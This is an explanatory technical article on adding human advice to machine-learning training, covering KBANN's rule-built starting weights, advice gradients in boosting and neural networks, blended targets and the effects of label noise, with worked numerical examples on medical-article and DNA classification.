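# Injecting human advice into neural network training through gradients and gates: methods, guarantees and failure modes

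## Background: how a network learns and where advice can enter

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised training, people supply examples with the right answers, called labels, and an algorithm changes the weights step by step until the network's answers are close to the labels.

Labels contain little of what people know. A physician who sorts articles by disease has reasons for each decision, but the network receives only the decisions. Advice is anything beyond the labels that a person supplies to guide training, such as a rule, a preference, a hint about which inputs matter or a written criticism. The idea goes back at least to the knowledge-based networks of the 1990s. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveys the many methods developed since.

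### A classifier of medical articles

In *Human-Guided Learning of Column Networks*, Das, Yu and colleagues (2019) tested advice on 19,717 abstracts from the medical database PubMed, with 44,338 citation links between them. Each abstract enters the network as 500 numbers, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. The network has to classify each article as being about type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes or neither.

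One piece of their advice was that an article citing work on obesity is probably about type 2 diabetes. This is a preference rule, an if-then statement that gives the preferred label when its conditions hold. Here the conditions are that the article cites another and that the cited abstract contains certain words, such as "fat". The rule is only generally true, since a study of weight gain in children on insulin could well cite obesity research and still be about type 1.

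### From scores to a training signal

The simplest network for this task gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the 500 inputs plus a constant. That makes 1,500 weights and three constants. Deeper networks put layers of hidden units in between, intermediate numbers that each depend on the layer before; Das and colleagues used ten layers of 40 units. Either way the last step produces one raw score per label, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

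$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

Suppose that for one article the logits are 0.5 for type 1, 1.0 for type 2 and 2.0 for neither. Their exponentials are 1.65, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 11.76, gives probabilities of 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. The network predicts "neither", but the label is type 2, so the target y is 0, 1, 0.

Cross-entropy loss measures the mismatch as $-\sum_j y_j \log p_j$. With a single correct label, this is the negative logarithm of that label's probability, here 1.46. The loss would be about 0.1 if that probability were 0.9 and about 4.6 if it were 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

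Training needs to know how the loss changes when each number in the network changes a little. The gradient is the list of those slopes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives it at the logits by putting the softmax formula into the loss, which gives

$$L = \log \sum_k \exp(z_k) - \sum_j y_j z_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

Training moves downhill, against the slope, so the signal that reaches each logit is $y_j - p_j$, the target minus the prediction.

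| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Prediction | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target minus prediction | −0.14 | +0.77 | −0.63 |

The type 2 logit should go up a lot, "neither" should come down nearly as much, and type 1 should come down slightly. Moving the logits by these amounts would raise the probability of type 2 from 0.23 to 0.52. Training cannot move the logits directly, so it changes the weights behind them. The change in a weight between a hidden unit and a logit is the step size times the signal times the unit's value. With a step size of 0.1 and a unit value of 0.5, the weight into the type 2 logit rises by about 0.04. If the unit's value is zero, the weight does not change. This is one reason a gate, a factor that multiplies a signal inside the network, can affect what the network learns as well as what it predicts.

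The identity also holds when the target spreads probability across several labels. A target of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 gives a signal of −0.04, +0.47, −0.43 for the same article. This suits advice, which often expresses a degree of preference. The target's entries must add up to one, however. *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) derives a signal in which the prediction is multiplied by the sum of the target's entries, so a person who gives two preferred labels a 1 each unintentionally doubles the prediction's weight in the signal.

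In practice, the algorithm averages the signal over a small batch of examples, updates the weights and moves on to the next batch. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Das and colleagues used 60 per cent of the diabetes articles for training, so with batches of 32, an epoch would take about 370 updates. The training signal from labelled examples is called the data gradient.

### Why labels may not suffice

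Das Gupta and Sheng (2022), in *A Roadmap to Domain Knowledge Integration in Machine Learning*, write that outside knowledge helps when data are limited, expensive or of poor quality. When data are limited, for example, a word may appear in none of the labelled abstracts. In the simplest network, the input for that word is then always zero, so the data gradient never changes its weights, even though a person may know what the word implies.

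Poor-quality labels do surprisingly little harm when the errors are random. Suppose 30 per cent of the type 2 articles are mislabelled, half as "type 1" and half as "neither". Over many similar articles, the average target is 0.15 for type 1, 0.70 for type 2 and 0.15 for neither, and the average signal falls to zero once the prediction matches that target. The network ends up less confident than it should be, but it still gives type 2 the highest probability.

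Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues calculated how much label noise a classifier can tolerate in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022). When errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels, the best possible classifier for c classes stays accurate until the share of errors reaches (c − 1)/c, which is two thirds for three classes. When all the errors in a class go to the same wrong label, the limit can be as low as one half, however many classes there are. Accuracy drops sharply beyond the limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of a method designed to cope with bad labels fell from 83 per cent at 40 per cent noise to 22 per cent at 60 per cent noise.

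*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves, for a two-layer network on idealised data, that training first fits the correctly labelled examples and only later memorises the mislabelled ones. Stopping early therefore prevents some of the damage from wrong labels.

These results assume that the errors follow no pattern in the inputs. *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* (Odom and Natarajan, 2018) describes systematic noise, where human or sensor error consistently gives certain types of example the wrong label. Suppose that whoever labelled the diabetes articles tended to assume that teenagers have type 1, and marked 70 per cent of the type 2 studies on teenagers that way. The average target for those studies is 0.7, 0.3, 0, and the prediction settles there. If those studies make up 5 per cent of the collection, only 3.5 per cent of all labels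 are wrong, far below either limit above. More articles from the same annotator would only reinforce the mistake. Stopping early probably would not help much either, since the network learns this error as it would any other regularity.

The harm from label errors depends on which examples are mislabelled. To construct a worst case, Oyen and colleagues mislabelled the examples farthest from the boundary between classes in artificial two-dimensional data. Accuracy dropped significantly at 10 and 20 per cent noise. On CIFAR-10, with 20 per cent of labels flipped according to visual similarity, all four methods stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy under noise that depended only on the class.

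Systematic errors can do less harm than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests reward models, which learn from graded human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Shifting the grades systematically barely changed accuracy, but random grades lowered it on one benchmark from 0.804 with a quarter of the labels corrupted to 0.722 with three quarters. A shift of the whole scale probably preserves the order of the answers, which is what such benchmarks test. Errors that lean one way in only one region of the inputs are the dangerous ones, because they move a decision boundary.

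Advice can correct such errors because it does not come from the labels. If the studies of teenagers cite obesity research, the obesity rule pulls them back towards type 2. But a rule also causes one-sided errors of its own. The obesity rule pushes the study of children on insulin, and every article like it, towards the wrong label. *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (2020) treats the noise in labels made by human rules as systematic and input-dependent in this way.

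### Where advice can enter

Advice can take forms other than the obesity rule. Odom and Natarajan also handle trade-offs between errors (missing a type 1 article might be worse than a false alarm) and monotonic relations (the more obesity studies an article cites, the more likely it is to be about type 2). Another form is privileged information, which consists of features available only during training, such as subject headings that a librarian added by hand. The survey by von Rueden and colleagues adds equations, simulation results, symmetries and direct human feedback.

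Advice of the same form can enter training at different points. For example, the earlier article, with predictions of 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63, could instead be labelled "neither" and cite a study of obesity. Without advice, the signal would then be −0.14, −0.23 and +0.37, which lowers the prediction for type 2.

Before training begins, someone could choose starting weights that make such a citation add 1.5 to the type 2 logit. The article would then start with type 2 at 0.57. Odom and Natarajan object that training may undo this head start to fit noisy labels, because nothing reapplies the advice once the data gradient starts changing the weights.

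Advice can also enter through the training target. A trade-off weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the advice counts relative to the data. With α at 0.3, the target becomes 0, 0.3, 0.7 and the signal becomes −0.14, +0.07, +0.07, so type 2 now rises slightly.

A third way to add advice is through the loss, using a rule penalty, an extra term that grows as the output violates the rule. As von Rueden and colleagues note, this term can depend on the inputs and predictions alone, so it also works on unlabelled articles. Changing the loss is sometimes equivalent to changing the target. *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks* (2022) treats training on rule-made labels as a special case of adding knowledge to the loss. In the example, combining a cross-entropy penalty of weight α with a data loss of weight 1 − α produces exactly the same signal as the blended target. The two methods differ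 when the penalty has another form.

Advice can also act on the hidden computation, for instance through a gate that increases the cited article's contribution to a hidden unit. This changes the prediction itself, and if the gate stays in place after training, it also changes predictions for new articles.

The last entry point is the gradient, after the algorithm has computed it from the data and before it changes any weights. A method can add an advice gradient, computed from the gap between the preferred label and the prediction. It can also block parts of the data gradient with a mask, which is a table marking where the advice applies, or use projection, which replaces the gradient with the nearest one that meets some condition. The altered gradient may not be the gradient of any loss function, and then it is hard to say what training is minimising.

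Two related practices fall outside this list. Von Rueden and colleagues include checks on a finished model, such as discarding predictions that conflict with known constraints, but these don't change the weights. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) presents a system that lets people or AI agents adjust settings such as the step size during a run. Halving the step size may rescue a run, but it does not give the network any information about diabetes.

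### What can become of the advice

A better score after adding advice does not establish that the advice was responsible. The network may have followed the advice, meaning that its predictions changed where the rule applies and in the way the rule's author intended. In that case, articles citing obesity research should be classified as type 2 more often, and the change should depend on the rule's content, so that a rule preferring type 1 would shift them toward type 1.

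Advice is misleading when following it makes the network perform worse. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can degrade performance. The error calculation doesn't prevent this, because it subtracts the prediction from the target in the same way whether the target is right or wrong.

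The easiest outcome to miss is that the advice's content has no effect. One version is empty satisfaction, where the network formally satisfies a rule without learning what the rule was meant to teach. Marra and colleagues describe a network that reads three images of handwritten digits and whose only supervision is the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by answering 0 for every image, because 0 + 0 = 0.

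A real improvement in the score can also come from something unrelated to what the rule states. A blended target is softer than a plain label and may keep a network from becoming overconfident whichever label the advice favours. A weight of 1 − α on the data also shrinks the data gradient, much as a smaller step size would. To test for such effects, one can shuffle the preferred labels, leave everything else unchanged and train again. If the gain remains, the content of the advice did not produce it. Das and colleagues ran a related test in which they deliberately changed the preferred labels to wrong ones. Overall accuracy is too coarse a measure for these questions. If a rule covers 5 per cent of the articles and turns half of those predictions from right to wrong, accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, and a small improvement elsewhere can hide the loss.

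## Writing rules into the starting weights

Advice can enter a network through its starting weights. The best-known method is KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), which Towell and Shavlik (1994) describe in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. KBANN turns if-then rules into a network that initially gives the same answers as the rules, then trains it on labelled examples in the usual way.

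### From a rule to a unit

Suppose a rule assigns "type 2" to any abstract that mentions obesity, adults and metformin, a drug for type 2 diabetes. KBANN makes each word an input unit, with value 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not. A rule's conclusion becomes an output unit if it is final, or a hidden unit if it serves only as a condition in other rules.

Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold θ (the "bias" in the paper) and passes the result through the logistic function:

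$$a = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left(\sum_j w_j a_j - \theta\right)\right)}$$

Every condition gets the same weight ω, or −ω if the rule requires the condition to be false. With P conditions that must be true, the threshold is (P − ½)ω. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4 because that worked well in practice, so the threshold for the three-word rule is 10.

| Words present | Weighted input | Input minus threshold | Output |
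|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Two | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| One | 4 | −6 | 0.002 |

The threshold is halfway between the input when every condition holds and the input when one fails. Adding a condition that the abstract must not mention children would add a weight of −4 and leave the threshold at 10. An abstract that contained the other three words but also mentioned children would then have an input of 8 and an output of 0.12.

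Alternative rules for the same conclusion need extra units. Suppose a second rule reaches "type 2" from four other words. If all seven words fed one unit, any threshold low enough for the first rule's three words to activate it would also let a mixture activate it, such as two words from each rule. So before building the network, KBANN rewrites the rules to give each alternative its own intermediate conclusion. The "type 2" unit then takes its input from these intermediate units, with weights of ω and a threshold of ω/2, so that one active alternative is enough to activate it.

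Towell's doctoral thesis contains proofs that the translation is correct, but the network matches the rules only if ω is large enough. At ω = 4, a rule with one missing condition outputs 0.12. If five alternative rules each fall one condition short, their combined input to the "type 2" unit is 2.38, above its threshold of 2, so the unit outputs 0.59 although no rule applies. At ω = 8, it would output 0.04. But a larger ω makes the rules harder to change, because the gradient passing back through a logistic unit is multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is the unit's output. For a satisfied rule, this factor is 0.105 at ω = 4 and 0.018 at ω = 8.

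### Making room for what the rules leave out

A network built only from the rules could not use anything the rules leave out. KBANN therefore numbers each unit by level, which is the length of the longest path to it from an input. It then adds input units for features that an expert considers relevant but no rule mentions, and extra hidden units if the user asks for them. It then links every unit to every unit in the next level, giving the new links a weight of zero.

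These links have no effect at first, but training can change their weights, because the change in a weight does not depend on its current size. If abstracts about children keep turning out to be about type 1, the link from "children" to the "type 2" unit will become negative. Finally, KBANN adds a small random number to every weight and threshold. Without this, two added hidden units with identical links would receive identical updates and stay identical.

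Training then uses backpropagation, the standard algorithm for passing the gradient back through the layers. The choice of loss matters more than usual because a rule-built network can start out confident and wrong. Suppose an output a is 0.01 and should be 1. Squared error multiplies the gap of 0.99 by a(1 − a), leaving a signal of about 0.01 at that output, while cross-entropy gives the full 0.99. Towell and Shavlik used cross-entropy and found that it improved training time and accuracy on new examples.

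### Recognising promoters

The main test concerned promoters, short DNA sequences that precede genes. The dataset contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, with four input units per letter. A colleague, Michiel Noordewier, drew 14 rules from the biological literature. The rules require particular letters at two contact sites, about 10 and 35 positions before the gene starts, and a suitable conformation, or twist, of the DNA.

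These rules are useless as a classifier because they recognise none of the 53 promoters. Real promoters seldom match the textbook pattern in full. In one contact pattern, each letter has a probability of about 0.85 of being right, so three letters would all be right only 61 per cent of the time if they varied independently. Training can loosen such a rule by lowering its threshold. In the diabetes example, lowering the threshold from 10 to 6 would let any two of the three words satisfy the rule. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, translated trained networks back into rules and found several that require only some of the listed letters.

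To measure accuracy, Towell and Shavlik left out one sequence at a time, trained on the other 105 and tested on the one left out. They repeated this for eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of random starting values, for a total of 11,660 trained networks. A sequence counted as an error only if the average output of the ten networks was wrong for most of the orderings. *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers* (Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik, 2002) lists the errors out of 106: KBANN made 4, a standard network with one hidden layer 8, a biologist's hand-made filters 12, a nearest-neighbour method 13 and the decision-tree program ID3 19.

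The lead over methods without rules is less certain than it appears from these counts. PEBLS, which classifies a sequence by its similarity to stored examples, made only four errors on the same data according to its developers, but Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce that figure with their own version of the program.

The learning curves are better evidence of what the rules contributed. Towell and Shavlik produced them by setting aside about a quarter of the sequences for testing and training on growing portions of the rest. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points below the standard network's with few training examples, and about four points below with the largest training set. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its error rate with 80, while the standard network needed more than 50.

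KBANN also did better than other systems that combined rules with examples. EITHER uses ID3 to make minimal corrections to the rules, and Labyrinth-k builds the rules into a hierarchy of concepts. Both had error rates at least five percentage points higher than KBANN's. FOCL, which is based on logic programming, had an error rate of 14.2 per cent with 80 training examples, compared with 7.5 per cent for KBANN. FOCL also needed slightly modified rules, because it could not start from a set that put every example in the same class.

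Part of KBANN's advantage over EITHER and Labyrinth-k came from backpropagation, which outperformed the learning methods underlying those systems even when none of them had rules. Towell and Shavlik therefore calculated the share of errors that each system removed relative to its underlying learning method. KBANN removed the largest share, so it also made better use of the rules.

### Shape, weights and content

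A rule-built network differs from a standard one in both shape and weights, so a better shape alone could explain the gain. To test this, Towell and Shavlik copied each promoter network and replaced the weights and thresholds set by the rules with random values within 0.5 of zero. The copies trained more slowly than the originals and made significantly more errors. They were also slightly less accurate than standard networks, but this difference was not statistically significant.

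Another possibility was that the rules helped mainly by identifying which DNA positions matter. Towell and Shavlik built standard networks whose hidden units were linked only to the positions named in the rules, then restored the missing links at random, 5 per cent at a time. These networks did worse than fully connected ones when no links were restored, but better once 5 per cent were. Their performance peaked at 15 per cent, still significantly behind KBANN. Identifying the relevant positions therefore accounts for some of the gain. Towell and Shavlik attribute the rest to the combination of the network's shape and weights, which supplies useful intermediate conclusions from the start.

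Neither test changed what the rules claimed. A further set of experiments did, by corrupting the promoter rules at random before building the network.

| Corruption | Effect on KBANN |
|---|---|
| Reversing conditions (present becomes absent) | Worse than a standard network at 30 per cent |
| Adding irrelevant conditions | Still better than a standard network at 50 per cent |
| Deleting whole rules | Still better with up to 10 per cent deleted |
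| Adding random rules | Little effect |

Reversals did the most harm. If someone reverses the metformin condition in the three-word rule, the weights become 4, 4 and −4 and the threshold becomes 6. The unit then outputs 0.12 for an abstract with all three words and 0.88 for one that lacks only metformin. To undo the error, training has to move the metformin weight from −4 to 4. An irrelevant extra condition is probably easier to repair, since lowering the threshold undoes most of the damage.

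Reversing conditions removed the advantage, even though it left the network's shape and the list of relevant positions intact. This is the best evidence in the paper that the content of the rules mattered. The result for random rules is much weaker evidence. Those rules had four conditions on average, so each would match about one sequence in 256, and many may never have applied to any example. The experiment therefore gives little information about false rules that apply often.

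Towell and Shavlik conclude that it is better to say too much than too little, but better to say nothing than something "absolutely false". They estimate that the promoter rules could have been up to 30 per cent more incorrect and still have helped. That estimate comes from one set of rules that was too strict, which is the kind of error KBANN handles best.

On an artificial problem, much smaller errors could stop a network from learning. In the second of the MONKS problems, a standard set of test problems, an example belongs to the class if exactly two of its six features have specified values. In their work on rule extraction, Towell and Shavlik started networks from 15 altered versions of the correct rule, and seven of them could not learn even their training examples. Replacing a single required condition with an irrelevant one could cause this failure. A standard network with random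 starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47 per cent of the 432 possible examples.

Towell and Shavlik had hoped that a badly advised network would end up behaving like one without advice. Instead, training got stuck in local minima, settings of the weights from which every small change increases the loss.

### When the data overtake the rules

The second DNA task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a gene's message. Each of the 3,190 examples was a sequence of 60 characters whose centre was the start of such a stretch, the end of one, or neither. The 23 rules classified 61 per cent of the examples correctly, mostly by labelling them "neither". They identified 40 per cent of the ends and only 3 per cent of the starts.

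Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, found that KBANN made less than half as many errors as a standard network when trained on 100 or fewer examples. But with the most data, its error rate was 6.4 per cent, against 5.5 per cent for the standard network. Towell and Shavlik later found a similar pattern, with KBANN about two points behind on the largest training set. At 900 examples, KBANN was 1.2 points behind on a simple average of errors, but slightly ahead when they averaged the outputs of ten networks before counting errors.

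They offer two explanations. One is that the splice-junction rules are sparse, with few intermediate conclusions, and so give the network little to build on. They could not test this because no richer set of rules existed. The other is that the rules keep the network close to the solution they describe, which hurts once there is enough data to find a better one. The learning curve fits this second explanation.

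The network's design may also have contributed. Noordewier and colleagues treated some rules as definitions and froze their weights. Only 12 of the 43 hidden units in their KBANN network could change during training, compared with 24 in the standard network. A fair test of the second explanation would need networks with equal trainable capacity.

### Limits of the method

KBANN accepts only propositional rules, which contain no variables. The obesity rule from the diabetes example contains a variable because it applies to any article that the abstract cites. To use it, someone would first have to compute an input such as "cites obesity research" for every article. The rules must also be acyclic, so no conclusion may depend on itself, even through other rules. This excludes the natural rule that an article is probably about type 2 diabetes if the articles linked to it are. KBANN also couldn't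 represent the "probably" in that rule, since every condition gets the same weight and a rule cannot express a degree of confidence.

The rules also determine the architecture. If they contain no intermediate conclusions, the network has no hidden units and can learn only a weighted vote of its inputs, unless the user adds hidden units. A long chain of rules produces a deep network, which was hard to train in the 1990s. If a rule is missing, training may have to distort an existing one to compensate. Someone who already has a suitable network, such as the ten-layer one that Das and colleagues used, cannot add rules by this method without rebuilding it.

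Training may discard advice that only sets the starting weights, as it did with the four conformation rules for promoters. That loss was probably harmless, since EITHER also dropped these rules and another system, LINUS, seldom used them. Towell and Shavlik infer that the positions in the rules matter less than the underlying biological hypothesis implies. But the procedure can't distinguish a bad rule from a good one that conflicts with mislabelled examples. Freezing the weights prevents training from changing any rule, including a wrong one.

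Towell and Shavlik describe a compromise, a penalty on moving the weights away from their initial values:

$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{(w_i - w_i^{\text{init}})^2}{1 + (w_i - w_i^{\text{init}})^2}$$

Here λ sets the penalty's strength. Each term levels off at 1, so the penalty discourages many small changes more than a few large ones. It was meant mainly to keep trained networks readable, and none of the experiments in the 1994 paper used it.

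### Keeping the advice active

In *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, Mooney and Shavlik (2021) acknowledge that this line of research never had the lasting impact of some other work of its time. Several later methods gave advice a role beyond the starting weights. Fung and colleagues added rules to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Each rule covers a whole region of the input space, and throughout training a penalty applies if the boundary leaves any of that region on the wrong side. On the promoter data, adding rules cut the errors from 9 to 5 out of 106, one more than KBANN made. In a test on breast cancer recurrence, two rules used by doctors covered only 32 of 110 patients and were right about 22 of them. A classifier fitted to the rules alone reached 66.4 per cent accuracy, about the same as a support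 vector machine trained on the patient data.

The perceptron, a simple linear classifier that learns from one example at a time, can take advice both at the start and during training. Kunapuli, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *The Adviceptron*, start it from weights computed from the rules alone. They then check each example against a blend of the current weights w and the weights r that the rules suggest. If the blend misclassifies the example, the new weights are

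$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)(w + \lambda \sigma y x) + \alpha r$$

where x is the example, y is its label (1 or −1) and λ is now the step size. The factor σ is 1 if the current weights misclassify the example and 0 otherwise, so the rules can change the weights even when the current prediction is correct. The trade-off weight α corresponds to 1 − ν in the paper. On the promoter data it was at most about 0.06, yet the error started much lower and fell faster than without advice.

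People can also give advice partway through training. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a person may think of a useful rule only after watching the program fail. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, used KBANN's techniques to insert such rules into a network that was already learning. Good advice increased the expected reward at whatever stage they gave it, and further learning refined the advice. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2006), in *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, instead made advice a penalty whose weight shrinks over time, so that experience gradually outweighs it. Wrong advice can keep doing harm if it stays active. Kunapuli, Maclin and Shavlik (2011), in *Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based SVMs*, note that imperfect rules can produce worse support vector machines,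 and propose a method for correcting the rules while the classifier learns.

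## Turning a rule into a second gradient

Training can erase a rule that KBANN writes into the starting weights. Das and colleagues instead compute a training signal from each rule and recompute it after every epoch. Their rules, unlike KBANN's, can also contain variables, so one rule can apply to thousands of articles.

### Matching a rule to articles

Das and colleagues define a preference rule as a modified Horn clause. A Horn clause is a list of conditions, all of which must hold, followed by one conclusion. Here the conditions are attributes of items or relations between them, and the conclusion marks one label as preferred. It can also mark a label as non-preferred; otherwise every other label counts as non-preferred. In their notation, the obesity rule is

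$$\text{HasWord}(e_1,\text{fat}) \wedge \text{HasWord}(e_1,\text{obese}) \wedge \text{Cites}(e_2,e_1) \Rightarrow \text{label}(e_2,\text{type 2})\uparrow$$

The variables e₁ and e₂ stand for any two articles, and the upward arrow marks the preferred label. Whoever writes the rule can narrow it by replacing a variable with a particular article.

Another of their examples is a search for articles on carcinoid metastasis, the spread of carcinoid tumours. If an article contains the word "domain" and cites an article containing "AI", the preferred label is "irrelevant", because the article probably uses the disease only as a test case for software.

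To find where a rule applies, the algorithm treats the collection as a graph, with articles as points and citations as arrows. The rule is a small graph pattern, and the algorithm searches for every place it fits. Suppose article A contains both "fat" and "obese", articles B and C cite A, and A cites D. The obesity rule then matches B and C, but not A or D, because it applies only to articles that cite an obesity article.

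The algorithm records the matches in masks that start as all zeros. The label mask has one row per article and one column per label, so for the diabetes data it is 19,717 by 3. A match for article B puts a 1 in the "type 2" column of B's row. An article that cites five obesity studies gets the same single 1 as an article that cites one. Two more masks record which word features and which citations the rule involves.

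Das and colleagues argue that advice is independent of noisy labels because experts usually give it before seeing the data. That is true of the obesity rule, but less clearly of a rule they used for classifying tweets, which favors the label "not about a disaster" if the user's other tweets usually aren't about disasters. Applying this rule requires knowing the labels of those other tweets. If those labels are wrong, the advice will probably repeat the error.

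### When several rules match

When an article matches rules with different preferred labels, Das and colleagues use the label shared by most of those rules. If the preferred label is type 2 for two rules and type 1 for a third, the advised label is type 2, at the same strength as if all three had the same preferred label. An idea that an expert words as two separate rules therefore counts twice.

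If the vote is tied, the advised label is the article's own label from the data. Both gradients then have the same target, which cancels the advice for that article. Suppose one rule supports type 1, another supports type 2, and the label is "neither". Both rules imply that the article is about diabetes, yet training pushes the prediction towards "neither" exactly as it would without them. One more rule for type 2 would break the tie and restore the advice at full strength.

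### Advice in boosted decision trees

The idea of a second gradient comes from boosting, which builds a model by adding up many small decision trees. In 2015, Odom, Khot and colleagues added expert rules to a version of boosting for relational data, which describes items and the links between them (*Knowledge-Based Probabilistic Logic Learning*).

Boosting relies on functional gradients, which give the slope of the loss for each example's score, as if every score could move independently, rather than for each weight in a model as ordinary gradients do. When the goal is to raise the log-likelihood (the negative of cross-entropy loss), the functional gradient for a label is I − P, where I is 1 if the example has the label and 0 if not, and P is the predicted probability of the label.

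Suppose four articles all start with a probability of 0.5 for type 2, and only the first two are labelled type 2. Their functional gradients are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. These gradients cover only the four articles, so to score others, boosting fits a small tree to them, splitting on features such as whether an article cites obesity research. It adds the tree's outputs to the scores, recomputes the gradients and fits the next tree.

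Odom and colleagues add the advice to these numbers before fitting each tree. With α as the weight on advice, the signal is

$$(1-\alpha)(I-P) + \alpha\,(n_t - n_f)$$

where n_t is the number of matching rules that prefer the label and n_f the number that would avoid it. (Their equation puts α on the data and their algorithm puts it on the advice. They found the method robust for α between 0.25 and 0.75, a range that is the same under either reading.)

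This count preserves the margin, unlike the vote that Das and colleagues use. Three rules to none gives 3, two to one gives 1 and a tie gives 0. But the advice term does not depend on P, so it stays the same size however closely the model already follows the rule. The thresholds below come from simple algebra that is not in the paper. If an example does not have the label but one rule prefers it, the signal reaches zero at P = α/(1 − α), so the model predicts the advised label once α exceeds one third. At α = 0.5 or above, the signal never reaches zero and each new tree pushes the score higher, so only the number of trees limits the model's confidence. The same happens at any positive α when the rule and the data agree.

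The experiments compared this method with boosting without advice, and with using the advice only as the first tree, which resembles KBANN's head start.

| Task | No advice | Advice as first tree | Advice at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling regions in images of fly nerve tissue | 69.3% | 91.6% | 99.1% |
| Choosing a lane in a driving simulator | 52.5% | 52.2% | 96.0% |
| Finding mitochondria in the fly images | 91.6% | 90.3% | 99.4% |

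In the driving task, Odom and colleagues trained the model on a driver who made systematically poor choices in certain situations and tested it against a driver who did not. The rule, which applied to 55 per cent of the training examples, was to stay in the lane unless there were cars ahead. Using the rule as the first tree made no difference, which supports the objection that training can undo advice given only at the start.

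These are favourable conditions, however. For the nerve images, Odom and colleagues introduced the label errors themselves and then gave advice about exactly the region that contained them. They did not test wrong advice. In the mitochondria task, accuracy on the regions that were mitochondria fell from 79.7 per cent without advice to 75.2 per cent with it. The overall accuracy does not show this loss because most regions are something else.

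In a test with random label errors, the task was to predict which actors had worked under which directors. Advice raised accuracy from 55.5 to 84.5 per cent with 5 per cent noise, and from 57.6 to 75.9 per cent with 25 per cent noise.

Odom and Natarajan later extended the method to privileged information. They train one model on the features available only during training and another on the ordinary features, then add α times the difference between the two models' predictions to the ordinary model's signal. This term does shrink as the predictions converge. On American football results, the method improved predictions for 18 of 31 teams, which is not much better than an even split. They set α in proportion to the share of examples on which the privileged model gives the observed label at least as high a probability as the ordinary model does. That makes sense if the labels are right, but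 systematically wrong labels would reduce the weight of good advice.

### The advice gradient

Das and colleagues bring this approach to neural networks with a different advice term. Their Proposition 1 starts from the log-probability of the advised label. With the advised label in place of the data label, the earlier derivation for cross-entropy applies with the sign reversed, and the slope for each logit is

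$$a_j - p_j$$

where a is 1 for the advised label and 0 for the others. This is the advice gradient. If a rule prefers the label that an article already has, the advice gradient and the data gradient are identical.

The advice gradient is a functional gradient, because it describes how the article's logits should move. Backpropagation converts it into changes to shared weights, which also affect the model's outputs for other articles, including some the rule does not match.

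Das and colleagues also derive a version for squared error, which multiplies the gap by 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the advised label. They stress that both versions depend on the gap between the advised and predicted labels, but the extra factor is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. As with KBANN, squared error would therefore make training slow to correct a confident mistake, even with good advice. It would also limit how much bad advice could weaken a confident correct prediction.

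### One blended label

Proposition 2 covers training on the labels and the advice together. The objective is 1 − α times the log-likelihood of the data label plus α times the log-probability of the advised label. The slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes, so the combined signal is

$$(1-\alpha)(y-p) + \alpha(a-p) = \big[(1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,a\big] - p$$

The left side is the proposition, where y is the data label. Collecting terms gives the right side, which is the ordinary signal for a blended label, as in the earlier example with α = 0.3.

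The blended label determines the final prediction. The following calculations are simple and do not come from Das and colleagues. They assume that the network can fit each distinguishable group of articles separately, that training continues until the average signal is zero, and that no other penalty acts on the weights.

In a task with two labels, if an article's data label is 0 and its advised label is 1, the blended target is α, and the signal is zero when the predicted probability of label 1 equals α. The article ends up with the advised label only if α is above 0.5. At α = 0.3, the rule raises the probability to 0.3, but the article is still classified as 0. Its cross-entropy loss cannot fall below 0.61, so a loss that levels off well above zero doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed.

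Now take a group of articles that the network cannot tell apart, all matching the same rule. A share q of them already carry the advised label, so their target is 1, while the rest have a target of α. On average, the prediction settles at

$$q + (1-q)\alpha = (1-\alpha)q + \alpha$$

This is above 0.5 when α is greater than (0.5 − q)/(1 − q).

| Share q of labels that agree with the rule | α needed for the advised label to prevail |
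|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.50 |
| 0.1 | above 0.44 |
| 0.3 | above 0.29 |
| 0.4 | above 0.17 |

The type 2 studies of teenagers from the earlier example have q = 0.3, because an annotator had marked 70 per cent of them as type 1. If a rule preferring type 2 matched all of them, α = 0.3 would be just enough to put type 2 ahead, at 0.51 to 0.49. The threshold is lower if the opposing labels are divided. With 30 per cent of the labels on type 2 and 35 per cent on each of the other two types, any α above 0.05 is enough.

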